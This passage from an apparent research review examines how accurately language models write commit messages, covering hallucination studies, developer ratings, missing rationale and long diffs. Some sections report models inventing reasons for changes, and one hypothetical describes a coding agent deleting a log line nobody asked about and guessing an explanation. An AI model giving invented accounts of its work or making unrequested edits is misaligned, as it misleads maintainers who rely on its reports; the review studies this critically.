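CCT5 generated the commit message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues class it as a hallucination because, they say, the change adds support for Nomad versions below 3. But the old code already used `ReadPeersJSON` for every version. The new code keeps it for versions below 3 and adds a different way of reading the file for version 3 and above. The version number also refers to the Raft protocol, not to Nomad. The programmer's own message was about adding support for "raft 3 protocol peers.json", which is close to the generated message. Whether the change was a fix or a new feature is debatable, but the generated message looks right, so the hallucination label seems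 wrong.

Another example labelled a hallucination is debatable. A programmer corrected a line of test code that checked the variable `$testCase` instead of `$testCaseClass`, and Llama described the change as fixing a typo. That might be a poor description of a bug, but some programmers would also call it a typo.

The two examples show that annotators' errors can raise the measured rate as well as lower it, since an annotator who misreads a diff may reject a true message. Two examples are too few to show how many of the 804 labels are doubtful.

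### Why the two error rates are not comparable

The 17% from Lopes and colleagues and the 14% to 22% from Liu and colleagues are similar largely by coincidence, so they should not be combined into an estimate that about one generated message in six is false. Lopes and colleagues tested ChatGPT, a general chatbot that they had not trained for the task, whereas Liu and colleagues had trained their models to imitate the messages in CommitBench. ChatGPT also had to justify every change, which gave it more opportunities to be wrong.

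The two papers also define "hallucination" differently. Lopes and colleagues applied the word to unsupported statements, usually about the reason for a change, and counted misread diffs separately. Liu and colleagues treat misread diffs as the main kind of hallucination. Comparing ChatGPT's 6% with Llama's 21.6% would therefore make ChatGPT look much better than the evidence justifies. The studies used different commits, and neither tested the other's models on its own sample.

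Each study's sample size limits the precision of its results. With 108 messages, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's error rate is about 11% to 25%, and the interval for its 6% hallucination rate is roughly 3% to 12%. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the intervals are about 10% to 19% for Qwen and 17% to 27% for Llama. The difference between Qwen and Llama is probably real if the labels are sound, but the difference between Qwen and CCT5 could easily be due to chance. These intervals don't account for annotators' mistakes.

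Liu and colleagues note that their results may not apply to commercial models, which they left out because of the cost. They also tried models of 70 and 72 billion parameters without extra training, but did not hand-check those models' messages because their BLEU scores were lower. The larger models may well have been more accurate despite their lower scores.

### Newer models

*LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a hand check of 2026 models. Two evaluators, an expert and a graduate student, scored messages by GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 50 commits without knowing who or what had written them. A correctness score of 5 meant that the diff or the linked issue supported every statement, a 3 allowed minor errors or unsupported information, and a 2 meant major factual errors. When given only the diff, the models averaged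 between 4.55 and 4.65, depending on the model and its settings.

These scores are high, but an average can't be converted into an error rate. An average of 4.6 could mean that 60% of messages scored 5 and the rest 4, or that 90% scored 5 and the other 10% scored 1 because they plainly contradicted the change. *CoRaCMG*'s three raters also scored correctness from 1 to 5, so their averages have the same limitation.

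Completeness scores were clearly lower, between 3.37 and 3.65 for messages generated from the diff alone. A 3 means the message describes the main change but omits important information. This suggests that recent models omit information more often than they get it wrong, although completeness included the purpose of the change, which the diff may not have revealed.

*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often generated commit messages claim changes that are absent from the code, but the messages were checked by a model rather than by hand. Six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote messages for 1,000 commits. One of the six, DeepSeek-V3, then judged all the messages, including its own. It found such claims in at most 1.5% of any model's messages, and in none of GPT-4.1's.

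Three developers labelled 300 messages to test the judge, and its answers to this question matched theirs 90.3% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that the developers found false claims in about 48 messages and that the judge missed about ten of those. It also seems to have wrongly flagged about 19 of the others. Most of those 19 must have come from the older generators in the sample, since the judge hardly ever flagged a language model's message. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge catches a language model's mistakes, which are likely to be more fluent and less obvious.

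The judge's results for human messages are also odd. They scored 49.6% for containing no invented changes, and between 48% and 50% for three other qualities, including logic and freedom from repetition. Four such different faults are unlikely to occur at nearly the same rate. A shared cause, such as a problem with the sample or the prompt, seems more likely than half of all human messages describing changes that never happened.

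Even with a perfect judge, checking for invented changes is a narrower test than the one Lopes and colleagues used, which required an accurate summary. KADEL, one of the older generators, scored 76% for containing no invented changes, largely by writing messages such as "Update" followed by a file name, which claim so little that they are seldom false. Only 13% of the older generators' messages met the standard Lopes and colleagues set.

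It is therefore unclear how far the error rate has fallen since early ChatGPT. Misread diffs have probably become much rarer as models have improved at reading code. Invented reasons may have declined less, because even a better model can't find a reason that isn't in the diff. Gong and colleagues found serious inconsistencies in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, but PR descriptions are a different kind of text, so this figure doesn't show how much the error rate for commit messages has fallen.

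A new hand count would also have to be larger than the old ones. If annotators checked 108 messages and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. To measure an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, they would need to check about 1,500 messages, more than Lopes et al. and Liu et al. checked combined.

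## Developers' ratings of model-written and human-written messages

People who compare commit messages without knowing who wrote them usually prefer those from language models, often by a wide margin. This is partly because the human-written messages in these comparisons are poor. High ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because raters in some studies were not asked about accuracy, and no study reports having the programmers who made the changes rate the messages.

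### How little programmers write

*Optimization is Better than Generation* (Li, Faragó and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Dyer and colleagues in which about 14% of the commit messages were blank, across more than 23,000 projects on SourceForge, an older code-sharing site. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) cites an earlier finding that over two-thirds of open-source messages were shorter than a sentence. Short messages can be adequate for small changes, but Tian and colleagues (2022) found that 44% of messages omitted either what changed or why, which suggests that many short messages are inadequate.

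In *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier over commits from popular GitHub projects to find messages that said both what changed and why. It accepted about a third of them. The real share was probably higher, because in testing the classifier had missed about half of the good messages.

Programmers may know the reason for a change but not write it down. The students in the 2023 study gave reasons when an application required them, but tended to leave them out with other tools.

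### Scores from raters

In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues asked three volunteers, a mix of postgraduates and industry professionals, to rate messages for 100 commits on a scale of 1 to 5. For each commit, the volunteers saw the diff and four messages in shuffled order: the programmer's own, one from COME (a smaller model trained on commits), and one each from GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V2, which had received 16 similar commits and their messages as examples. Half of the commits came from an established benchmark and half from a newer collection that starts in 2022. The table gives the average for the older half first.

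| Quality | Programmer | COME | GPT-3.5-Turbo | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 3.55 / 3.65 | 3.15 / 3.16 | 4.08 / 3.99 | 4.05 / 4.13 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 / 4.25 | 4.37 / 4.16 | 4.59 / 4.51 | 4.44 / 4.55 |
| Expressiveness | 4.31 / 4.49 | 4.09 / 4.19 | 4.71 / 4.61 | 4.69 / 4.62 |

COME had the best BLEU score on the established benchmark (25.07, against 18.04 for GPT-3.5-Turbo), but the volunteers found its messages the least informative. Wu and colleagues blame the poor quality of the human-written reference messages. COME was trained on similar messages and tended to reproduce them, which raised its BLEU score. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had the higher BLEU score on newer commits from the same projects (32.99 to 28.63), although the volunteers rated the newer human messages only slightly higher than the older ones. COME was trained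 on older commits and seems to have performed poorly on new ones.

Xue and colleagues also found that the ranking changed with the reference messages. On a sample of ordinary commits, GPT-3.5 did no better on automatic metrics than RACE, an older generator that uses a similar past commit as a guide. On commits they had selected because the human-written messages stated both what changed and why, GPT-3.5 scored 26.15 on BLEU and RACE scored 19.90.

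Wu and colleagues then examined 200 of the two language models' messages that had scored zero on all four formulas. Two of the researchers judged 58.5% of them correct. In one case, a programmer had written only "Update urls.js" for a change to a web address in the Czech version of a program. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "Fix wrong URL for Adobe third party in Czech version", which is more useful. But the diff only adds "_cz" to the address and doesn't show that the old one was wrong. DeepSeek-V2 wrote "Update Czech third-party URL", which doesn't make that claim.

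The study by Xue and colleagues scores several qualities separately, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from 2023. Sixteen full-time developers each rated messages for ten commits in a programming language they knew, using a three-point scale. In the averages below, 3 is the best possible rating.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | Gemini and two LLaMA models | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
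| Accuracy | 2.71 | 1.61 to 1.82 | 1.51 |
| States what changed | 2.59 | 1.76 to 2.06 | 1.55 |
| States why | 2.20 | 1.45 to 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Readability | 2.83 | 2.40 to 2.51 | 2.20 |
| Willingness to adopt | 2.28 | 1.69 to 1.82 | 1.49 |

"Accuracy" meant matching the meaning of the programmer's message, so a true message that made a different point could score lower. The developers did not rate the human messages separately. For the last row, they imagined they had written the code and said whether they would use the message. Even GPT-3.5 scored only moderately well in that row.

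In *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and model-written messages for correctness and completeness. Two of the researchers rated nine messages for each of 370 commits from Apache open-source projects. The human messages averaged 3.56 out of 5 for correctness and 2.69 for completeness, while GPT-4.1, given only the diff, averaged 4.87 and 4.43. Even the lowest-scoring model, DeepSeek R1, averaged well above the programmers on both measures. The dataset had already excluded human messages of fewer than five words, so these did not lower the human averages.

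The human-written messages scored 3.56 for correctness, perhaps more because they were vague than because they were false. GPT-4.1's messages scored 4.87. A message that plainly contradicted its diff should have scored low, so this high score suggests that such messages were rare, at least among changes of up to 300 lines. GPT-5.5 also scored highly for correctness in the 2026 ratings by Ren and colleagues.

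### A blind ranking by Apache developers

Li and colleagues asked 22 Apache developers to rank four messages for each of ten commits, without telling them where the messages came from. The programmer had written one. GPT-4 had written another from the diff and related project information, and a third by repeatedly rewriting the programmer's message, adding one kind of project information at a time. The fourth, omitted from the table, came from a tool that completes a message the programmer has started.

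| Criterion | Programmer's message | GPT-4 from scratch | GPT-4 rewriting the programmer's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why | 9% first, 48% last | 20% first, 10% last | 65% first, 7% last |
| Covers the changes | 5% first, 62% last | 25% first, 6% last | 63% first, 7% last |
| Concise | 45% first, 13% last | 12% first, 15% last | 7% first, 60% last |
| Well written | 12% first, 45% last | 32% first, 11% last | 39% first, 15% last |

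According to the paper's abstract, the rewritten messages outperformed the others 88.2% to 95.4% of the time. Those figures come from two researchers' rankings of messages for 76 commits. The developers put the rewritten messages first in 39% to 65% of rankings on the same three criteria, which exclude conciseness. Both groups favored the rewritten messages, but the gap is a reason for caution about studies in which researchers do all the rating, including the one by Xiong and colleagues. The developers' results are also limited because all 220 rankings concern the same ten commits.

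Two of the criteria also favour the format of GPT-4's messages. A message could score well on explaining why only if it stated the type of change, such as a fix or a new feature, which GPT-4 received as part of its input. It also had to account for every changed file to score well on coverage, so a programmer who sensibly left out a trivial file would score lower.

Nobody asked the developers which message they would choose overall. If they cared most about brevity, they might well have chosen the human one. The automatic evaluators that guided the rewriting program gave messages from every source the same top average for conciseness, so their scores did little to keep the program's messages short. Wan and colleagues compare a precise human message with a generated one that lists every affected file and function, and conclude that current metrics cannot determine which is better. They think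 the answer may depend on the project, and that models may need instructions to omit less important details.

### What users do with suggested messages

In the logs that Tsvetkov and colleagues published from JetBrains' Python editor, users left 78% of generated messages unchanged. Those messages came from only 33% of users. The other 67% of users edited all of the remaining messages. If the two groups don't overlap, as the percentages suggest, people who never edited a message used about seven times as many per person as people who did, so the 78% mostly reflects a minority of heavy users.

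When people edited a message, they often changed a lot. The most common edit was roughly 225 characters, before the researchers adjusted for message length. Many users may therefore have either accepted a message whole or largely rewritten it.

The experts whom Tsvetkov and colleagues recruited changed every message in the published set, but they had been told to edit the messages, so this doesn't necessarily mean their verdict was harsher. They may also have skipped messages that needed no work, since 11 people with 15 commits each could have produced 165 edited versions and the set contains 57. The messages they were given were also about 1.8 times as long as those in the editor, so they had more to cut.

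Unlike the raters in the other studies, these users knew their own changes and could have spotted a false reason for a change immediately, but the logs don't record whether they read the messages. The logs date from spring 2024, when the models were much weaker, and no newer public data of this kind seems to exist.

### What raters can judge

The developers in Li and colleagues' study could consult related project information, but they could check a message's stated reason for a change only if somebody had recorded that reason. One rewritten message that Li and colleagues present as a success describes the removal of a parameter, a value passed to a piece of code. The message states that the value was already available elsewhere, which a reader can check in the code. It also states that the removal makes the code more readable and easier to maintain, but that would be true of almost any tidying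 and may not be why the programmer made the change.

Raters who rely on the diff can also underrate a good human message. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a programmer wrote "Fix DAGs being deactivated as 'deleted'" (a DAG is a kind of workflow). The model wrote that the change used a relative path when deactivating workflow files, and added a test. A rater can check the model's version against the diff line by line. The human message gives the symptom, which a maintainer would search for after workflows had disappeared, but a rater who sees only the diff has less to check it against.

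All the raters had access to the diffs, but it is unclear how closely they read them. Each of Xiong and colleagues' two raters had to give 9,990 scores, rating 3,330 messages on three scales. Li and colleagues gave their developers only ten commits to avoid overloading them. A simple test would be to plant false messages among the candidates and see whether raters score them lower, but none of these studies reports doing this.

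The raters may also have guessed which messages came from a model. Xiong and colleagues shuffled the order, but in their published examples of differing styles, every generated message begins with a label such as "fix(dag_processing):" and no human message does. The raters were two authors who had worked with the models' output, so they would probably have recognised the format.

Fluent writing can make an error harder to notice. Xue and colleagues give an example in which a programmer changed an error message to state how long the program had waited. The changed line is in a method called onTimeout, but GPT-3.5 placed the fix in "the on close method", apparently because the name onClose appears just above it in the diff. RACE, which had the lowest average readability rating, described the change correctly. One developer praised GPT-3.5's messages in particular, saying that they "succinctly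 and fluently describe the specific issues being addressed". The developer was rating readability, not accuracy, but the example shows that readability scores are a poor guide to whether a message is correct.

There is some evidence that raters don't simply reward polish or length. Xiong and colleagues found that adding related code to the models' input raised scores for completeness, lowered them for clarity and barely changed them for correctness. In the study by Xue and colleagues, developers rated Gemini's messages as more readable than LLaMA-7B's (2.51 against 2.40) but were slightly less willing to adopt them (1.69 against 1.82). These differences are small, and neither study measured the effect of length or fluency on messages that were equally accurate. Wu and colleagues had no scale for correctness, so their results can't show whether the volunteers gave lower scores to messages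 that were confident but wrong.

### Vague messages and false ones

The best argument for generated messages is that human-written ones are often bad. If a programmer would otherwise write "Update urls.js", almost any accurate sentence about the change is an improvement. Lopes and colleagues found that 42% of ChatGPT's messages were better than the originals, which supports this argument even though that early model also made many mistakes.

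A false message can be worse than an empty one, because a maintainer who would have opened the diff if the message were blank may stop at a plausible explanation. Suppose that reading a diff takes five minutes and that believing a false message wastes two hours. If readers trust generated messages without checking them, replacing blank messages saves time only if fewer than one in 24 is false. If a mistake wastes only 20 minutes, the limit is one in four. The acceptable error rate depends heavily on what people use the messages for. Someone tracing a security bug needs a much lower rate than someone skimming last week's work.

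This reply is weaker for vague messages than for blank ones, because a message about a routine update can discourage people from opening the diff, as in the event-stream attack. Human-written messages can also be plainly false, so a fair comparison would need the error rates of both human-written and model-written messages, and these studies don't measure either.

Anyone can generate a message from the diff later, probably with a better model, but the programmer's reasons for the change may be lost by then. Accepting a generated message without adding those reasons leaves them unrecorded, just as a blank message would. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's from-scratch messages missed some context that the programmers had considered in 177 of 381 commits (46.5%). One programmer, for example, had explained that a change fixed a compilation error left by an earlier merge. When the Apache developers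 ranked messages on how well they explained why a change was made, they most often put first the messages that had started from the programmer's own words, although GPT-4 had also received extra information about the code.

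## Tests of whether a model can supply the reason for a change

A diff seldom shows why someone made a change, because different reasons can lead to the same edit. Raising the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds could fix a bug in which long reports failed, follow a new company rule on downloads, or satisfy one customer with a slow connection. A maintainer who later wants to lower the timeout needs to know the reason, because lowering it is harmless if it was raised for a rule the company has since dropped but risky if long reports still need the extra time.

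Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation*, give an example from the Apache Isis project. The diff upgraded the Javassist library from version 3.18.1 to 3.19.0. The related issue was about memory errors caused by the program repeatedly creating new objects through that library. The programmer's message mentioned only the new version, as did the message a language model generated from the diff alone.

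Even the general type of a change, such as a fix or a new feature, is hard to tell from the diff. Li and colleagues report that their original classifier identified the type correctly for 53.6% of commits, and for 81.0% when they added the programmer's message to its input. Older classifiers by other researchers improved by about 20 percentage points with the same addition. Part of the improvement may be circular if the people who assigned the correct types relied on the messages.

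When a generated message gives a reason, the model may have found it in a record, such as an issue, or inferred it. An inferred reason may be wrong, and the message alone rarely shows whether it is. ChatGPT inferred a reason for the Android cursor change, and the project's dates showed that it was wrong. To distinguish correct inferences from wrong ones, a test needs independent evidence of the programmer's reason, and that evidence often doesn't exist.

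### The reasons programmers write down

Programmers leave out the reason more often than the change itself. In the five Java projects that Tian and colleagues studied, about 28% of messages described the change but not the reason, about 12% gave the reason but not the change, and 65 messages (4%) gave neither. The researchers sorted 252 messages that they had classed as covering both to find out how they express a reason.

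| How the message gives the reason | Messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a problem | 70 | Unexpected input from a web server can crash the program |
| Points to a requirement | 46 | A setting in the documentation no longer exists |
| States an aim | 22 | To make a class easier to extend |
| Implies that the change was needed | 72 | Tests usually go in the same package as the code they test |
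| Leaves out an obvious reason | 49 | A corrected typo |

The numbers add up to more than 252 because some messages gave reasons in more than one way. The most common method, used in 50 messages, was to describe where and how an error occurs. A bug fix's diff may show how the programmer prevented the error, but a model would usually need the bug report to learn what users saw or how often the error happened.

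Other reasons are easy to imitate. In 39 messages, the programmer justified the change by its benefits, such as making the code easier to read or maintain, and a model can claim those benefits for almost any cleanup. For the 49 messages where the reason was obvious, such as a typo fix, having a model add a reason helps little, and the reason may be wrong.

Some communities record reasons much more carefully. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024), in *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, studied commit messages for the kernel's out-of-memory killer, which shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. They labelled each sentence as a decision, a reason, a supporting fact or a combination of these. They found a reason in 98.9% of commits, and experienced developers gave reasons in about 60% of their sentences.

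These figures are probably near the upper limit for human-written messages. Dhaouadi and colleagues chose this part of Linux because they expected its messages to explain changes well. They also labelled generously, counting a word such as "fix" or "cleanup" as a reason and often keeping everyone's labels when annotators disagreed.

In one of their examples, the reason for the change appears only in the third sentence. The first sentence introduces a separate limit on how often the out-of-memory killer may write to the log, and the second explains that the whole kernel currently shares one limit. The reason for the separate limit is that another part of the kernel might flood the log and use up the shared allowance. Many older generators were trained only on first sentences, so their training data would have left this reason out.

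### What a model with project information still missed

Li and colleagues built OMG (Omniscient Message Generator) to give GPT-4 more information than the diff alone. GPT-4 can use tools to look up the titles of linked issues and pull requests, summaries of the changed methods and classes, and other project information, and it then writes a message from what it finds. OMG produced the from-scratch messages that the Apache developers ranked in the 2025 follow-up.

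Two of the researchers compared OMG's messages with the programmers' own and found that 177 of 381 (46.5%) lacked some context. "Context" here means any information that helped the programmer write the message, so this figure is not an error rate or a count of missing reasons. The researchers inferred this information from the programmer's message and checked the code and project records to see whether it was needed. They could not detect reasons the programmer left out, so OMG may have missed more than they counted. They may also have inferred information that some programmers never used.

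They sorted the missing information into eight themes. Some messages lacked more than one kind.

| Missing information | Commits | Did the researchers build a tool to retrieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change, where the message cites no issue or pull request | 88 | No |
| Methods that the changed code calls | 44 | Yes |
| Project requirements and recommended practices | 43 | No |
| Types of the variables involved | 27 | Yes |
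| Related changes in the project's history | 17 | No |
| Code surrounding the changed lines | 13 | Yes |
| Personal mistakes, such as copy-and-paste errors | 11 | No |
| Errors when compiling or running the program | 9 | No |

In one commit, a programmer made a test skip a computer named "master" because a method called `getComputer` could not access it. According to OMG's message, the test excluded "master" so that it would check only the other computers, which merely restates the change. The real reason was in the code of `getComputer`, outside the diff, but a tool can retrieve code like this automatically.

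The three kinds of information that the new tools can retrieve account for only 84 of the 252 gaps in the table. For the rest, Li and colleagues judged that automatic retrieval would fail or add too much noise. For example, they considered compiling and running each program before and after the change, but got only 33% of the versions to work. Existing methods for matching commits to issues were also too unreliable, and information about personal mistakes was often only in the programmer's memory.

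Their remedy is to rewrite the programmer's own message step by step, the method the Apache developers preferred for explaining why a change was made. Giving GPT-4 all the project information at once worked less well. Both researchers who compared the two versions ranked the step-by-step message higher for explaining the reason in 25.4% of commits and lower in 4.2%. But the all-at-once version also lacked the automatic scoring that guided the step-by-step version, so the order of the information may not explain the difference.

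The comparison with human messages shows when OMG missed a reason the programmer had written down. It doesn't show how often OMG gave a wrong reason instead, because the researchers counted missing information rather than false statements.

### Adding the issue to the diff

An issue often describes the problem that led to a change, so it is an obvious input to give the model. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2026 on 1,061 commits from Apache projects, using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. The models wrote messages from the diff alone and from the diff with the full issue. Two other versions of the input either added a similar earlier commit with its issue and message or replaced the issue with a structured summary.

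The table shows averages across the four model settings. The ratings, from 1 to 5, cover the hand-checked sample of 50 commits.

| What the model received | BLEU | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 14.5 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Diff and issue | 17.9 | 3.66 | 4.63 |
| Diff, issue and similar earlier commit | 23.2 | 3.23 | 4.41 |
| Diff and structured summary of the issue | 16.2 | 3.70 | 4.61 |

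Giving the models the full issue raised BLEU by nearly a quarter, but completeness, which included the purpose of the change, rose by only 0.16 points. Completeness fell slightly for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning. Giving the models the similar earlier commit raised BLEU further but lowered both ratings, perhaps because the models copied details that didn't fit the new change. The gains in BLEU are therefore weak evidence that the models found more of the reasons for the changes.

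Issues may still be useful for this purpose despite the small gain. The instructions were to write a concise commit message and didn't mention giving a reason. The sample output described adding a check to a piece of code but didn't explain why the check was needed. A model that followed this example could produce a good message without using the issue's description of the problem.

The correctness scores also can't separate a true reason from a false one when neither is mentioned in the issue or the diff, because both would count as unsupported, though the scores do help to identify reasons found in the issue. This may partly explain why the programmers' own messages averaged only 4.01 for correctness, since programmers can know reasons that they never put in an issue. Vague or mistaken messages could also have lowered that average.

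Extended reasoning did not clearly help. With only the diff, GPT-5.5's completeness score was 3.37 with high reasoning effort and 3.50 without it. The difference is small, but it suggests that the models mostly lacked information rather than reasoning time.

Many commits have no issue to add. Ren and colleagues dropped 142,339 of 249,830 commits (57%) from their data because they could not identify an issue reference in the message. A linked issue can also mislead, because the commit may solve only part of the problem or include other changes. A model given the issue could then write that the commit fixed the whole problem.

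### Using inferred reasons to match commits with issues

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a generated message helps to find the commit that resolved an issue. Their system, TraceMsg, uses the language model Qwen3.6-Plus and works in several steps:

1. The model writes a message from the diff alone, with one part on what changed and another on the likely reason.
2. Given an issue, a search program selects the 2% of candidate commits whose messages are closest in meaning to it.
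3. The model ranks these commits, and the top ten go through to the next step.
4. For each of the ten, the model compares the issue with the commit, using patterns from past fixes, and rewrites the reason.
5. The model ranks the ten again.

The test covered 2,503 issues from six Apache Java projects. After the first ranking, the correct commit was in first place for 69.7% of issues on average, compared with 51.1% when the researchers removed the reasons from the messages. The model had written these reasons without seeing any issue, so the difference is some evidence that it can infer useful reasons from a diff. The difference doesn't measure how many reasons were correct, because a vague reason might help to match an issue just by describing the change in more general words, and a correct one might fail because another commit looked similar.

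Rewriting the reasons increased how often the correct match ranked first, to 89.3% of cases. The best of four combinations of existing systems, which matched issues to unchanged messages, reached 78.9%. These results are much better than those of the matching methods that Li and colleagues had rejected as too unreliable, although the tests aren't directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues removed issues with brief descriptions or unclear links, and kept only 57% of the original set. They also started with an issue and looked for its commit, whereas a message generator would start with a commit that might have no issue.

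The rewritten reasons call for more caution than the original ones. For most issues, only one of the ten candidate commits was the actual fix. If the model rewrites the reasons for the other nine to suit the issue, it invents a connection. The same commit can also get a different reason for each issue searched. The researchers sensibly use the rewritten reasons for ranking and keep the original messages. The better ranking shows that rewriting helps distinguish the correct commit from the others, but not that the reasons given for the others are true.

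People also rated messages for 120 commits on how well they explained the cause of the change. TraceMsg averaged 3.71 out of 5. Two systems that were not given the issue scored lower. ERICommiter, which was instructed to give a reason, averaged 3.09, and CoRaCMG, which was instructed only to write a concise message, averaged 1.85. All three systems used the same model, so asking for a reason seems to matter a good deal even if the model has to infer it. But the lowest rating covered both uninformative and misleading messages, so these averages don't show how often the inferred reasons were wrong.

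In an example from Apache Ignite, a programmer had added a setting for data arriving from Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. ERICommiter's message correctly described the setting as a way for users to choose how keys were extracted. According to the issue, Kafka's keys could be empty, and TraceMsg's message described the setting as a way to prevent failures when they were. ERICommiter's message gave the setting's purpose, inferred from the diff, but not the problem that led someone to request it.

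### Searching the project's records for reasons

The reasons for a change are often scattered across several records. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to OkHttp, a library for sending requests over the web. The commit message said only that the commit dropped support for a feature called ALPN. A comment in the code mentioned a bug in Android 4.4, and two issues explained that the feature could crash programs on that version. One of the issues also recorded the alternatives the developers had considered.

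To see how common this is, the researchers drew 63 commits from Tian and colleagues' collection. They labelled each sentence in the commit messages, issues, pull requests, code reviews and code comments. They separated a change's goal from the need behind it. For instance, the goal might be to let a method accept other status codes, while the need is that tests can't currently check responses with those codes.

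Sun and colleagues found a goal for 61 of the 63 commits, but a need for only 34 and alternatives for only nine. So for almost half of the commits, a person who read all these records would not have found an explicit explanation of why the change was necessary. Some of the missing reasons may have been in chats or mailing lists, which the researchers left out because they weren't consistently available. Others may have been too obvious to write down. The researchers also excluded unusually large commits and those that mixed unrelated changes, whose reasons may be harder to trace.

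Their tool, Argus, uses a language model to find sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative, and then combines them into a short summary. On 50 commits that the researchers had not used to develop it, Argus found 93.2% of the sentences they had labelled. Its precision was 51.4%, so nearly half of the sentences it picked were wrong according to the researchers' labels. The researchers left irrelevant issues and pull requests in the test because a real search would return some too.

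Argus's summaries were still rated as accurate when compared with summaries the researchers wrote from the records. Twelve Java programmers also found its summaries useful for understanding 18 unfamiliar changes. This kind of test can show whether a tool faithfully reports a recorded reason, but not whether the record was right or whether a model could correctly infer an unrecorded reason.

### Whether a coding agent knows the reason

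A coding agent that describes its own change has the original request and access to the code, and it may have seen the error it was trying to fix. It could in principle supply five of the eight kinds of information that OMG missed: the purpose of the change, the called methods, the variable types, the surrounding code, and errors from compiling or running the program. These five kinds account for 181 of the 252 gaps. The count is only a rough guide, because humans wrote the commits and an agent may still leave out information it has.

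These studies offer indirect evidence about agents. The test by Ren and colleagues comes closest to an agent's situation, because agents are often given an issue as their task. Reading the issue did little to make the models' output more complete, but the instructions hadn't asked for a reason, so an agent told to explain its change might do better.

A request to an agent may also leave out the reason for the change. For example, "raise the timeout to 60 seconds" doesn't explain why a longer timeout is needed. The project records that Sun and colleagues read also lacked the reason for many commits, and people may well write to agents in a similar way. If the agent then adds "because the report server has become slower", it is guessing, just like a model given only the diff.

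Agents also make decisions that the request doesn't cover. An agent asked to raise the timeout might delete the log line because it seemed unnecessary. The reason for that deletion wouldn't be in the request, though it might be in the session record.

Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same tasks with and without the reason for the change. They would know the true reason in every case, so they could count how often the agents repeated it, inferred it correctly, invented another or wrote that it was unknown.

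## Large and tangled changes as a source of omissions

Even a model given the reason for every edit may leave some edits out of its description. The tool may cut a long diff before it reaches the model, or the model may miss part of what it receives. A model that processes the whole diff can still lack room to describe several unrelated changes in a short text. Larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) help with long diffs, but not with limits on the description's length.

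### Diffs that are cut short

Older generators could read only short diffs, so researchers discarded long ones or cut them to fit. *Assessing Language Models for Salient Class Identification* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Huang and colleagues that predicts which changed classes matter most (a class is a unit of code in languages such as Java). The system gives those classes to the generator first, so any cut falls on the others. This protects the main change but makes smaller ones more likely to be omitted.

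Current models can read much longer diffs, but the tools built on them may still set limits. Copilot's pull-request summaries, for example, skip files with more than 400 changed lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, 400 lines is only about 4,000 tokens, which a current model can easily read. The limit therefore comes from the tool's design, and a better model would not remove it.

It is harder to tell whether models overlook parts of the diffs they do receive. ChatGPT in early 2023 tended to describe only the beginning of a long diff. Xiong, Cai and colleagues tested newer models on a related task, using 7,911 commits from Apache Java projects. Each commit changed at least two classes, and the models had to pick out the main ones. A class counted as main if the programmer had named it in the commit message. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

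| Commits | Every class sorted correctly | Correlation with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Diff of up to 1,000 tokens | 77.0% | 0.66 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 tokens | 73.6% | 0.68 |
| More than 2,000 tokens | 64.2% | 0.67 |
| One main class | 74.4% | 0.70 |
| Two main classes | 32.6% | 0.57 |
| Three or more main classes | 23.3% | 0.52 |

Xiong, Cai and colleagues conclude that longer diffs tend to make the models perform worse. But longer diffs usually contain more classes, and a single mistake fails the whole commit. A model that gets each class right 90% of the time would sort every class correctly in 81% of commits with two classes, but in only 53% of commits with six. The correlation in the last column (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect answers) avoids this problem, and it hardly changed with length. The test provides little evidence about very long diffs, because about two-thirds of the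 diffs had fewer than 1,900 tokens.

The number of main classes made a clearer difference, since the correlation fell as well. The published percentages imply that about 400 commits had two main classes but only about 30 had three or more, so the last row is uncertain. GPT-5.4 wasn't writing messages in this test, and the labels depend on what each programmer chose to mention. Still, the results suggest that a change with several main points is harder to summarise than one that is merely long.

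The total number of classes had a less regular effect. GPT-5.4 sorted every class correctly in 74.3% of commits with two to four classes, 60.9% of those with five to ten, and 72.6% of those with 11 or more. Xiong, Cai and colleagues suggest that the largest commits often contain one dominant change that spreads to many classes. For example, renaming a function that fifty files use produces a long diff that one sentence can describe completely.

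Larger context windows have therefore removed most of the need to cut diffs, but tools still impose limits. These results also don't establish whether models overlook parts of very long diffs.

### Short texts about several changes

The first line of a commit message is short by convention, and some generators enforce this. *CommitLLM* (2026) presents a system that restricts a language model's output and then trims it. Most of its messages are 30 to 50 characters long, and none exceeds 72. According to the paper, programmers would immediately disable a tool that wrote a 200-character paragraph for one commit in four.

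The invented change to the report timeout shows how such a limit can lead to omissions. "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" has 46 characters, which is within the usual range. Adding "and remove the log line" brings it to 70, still within the maximum, but a third change of similar length would not fit. The model would have to leave something out or use a vague phrase such as "Update report code".

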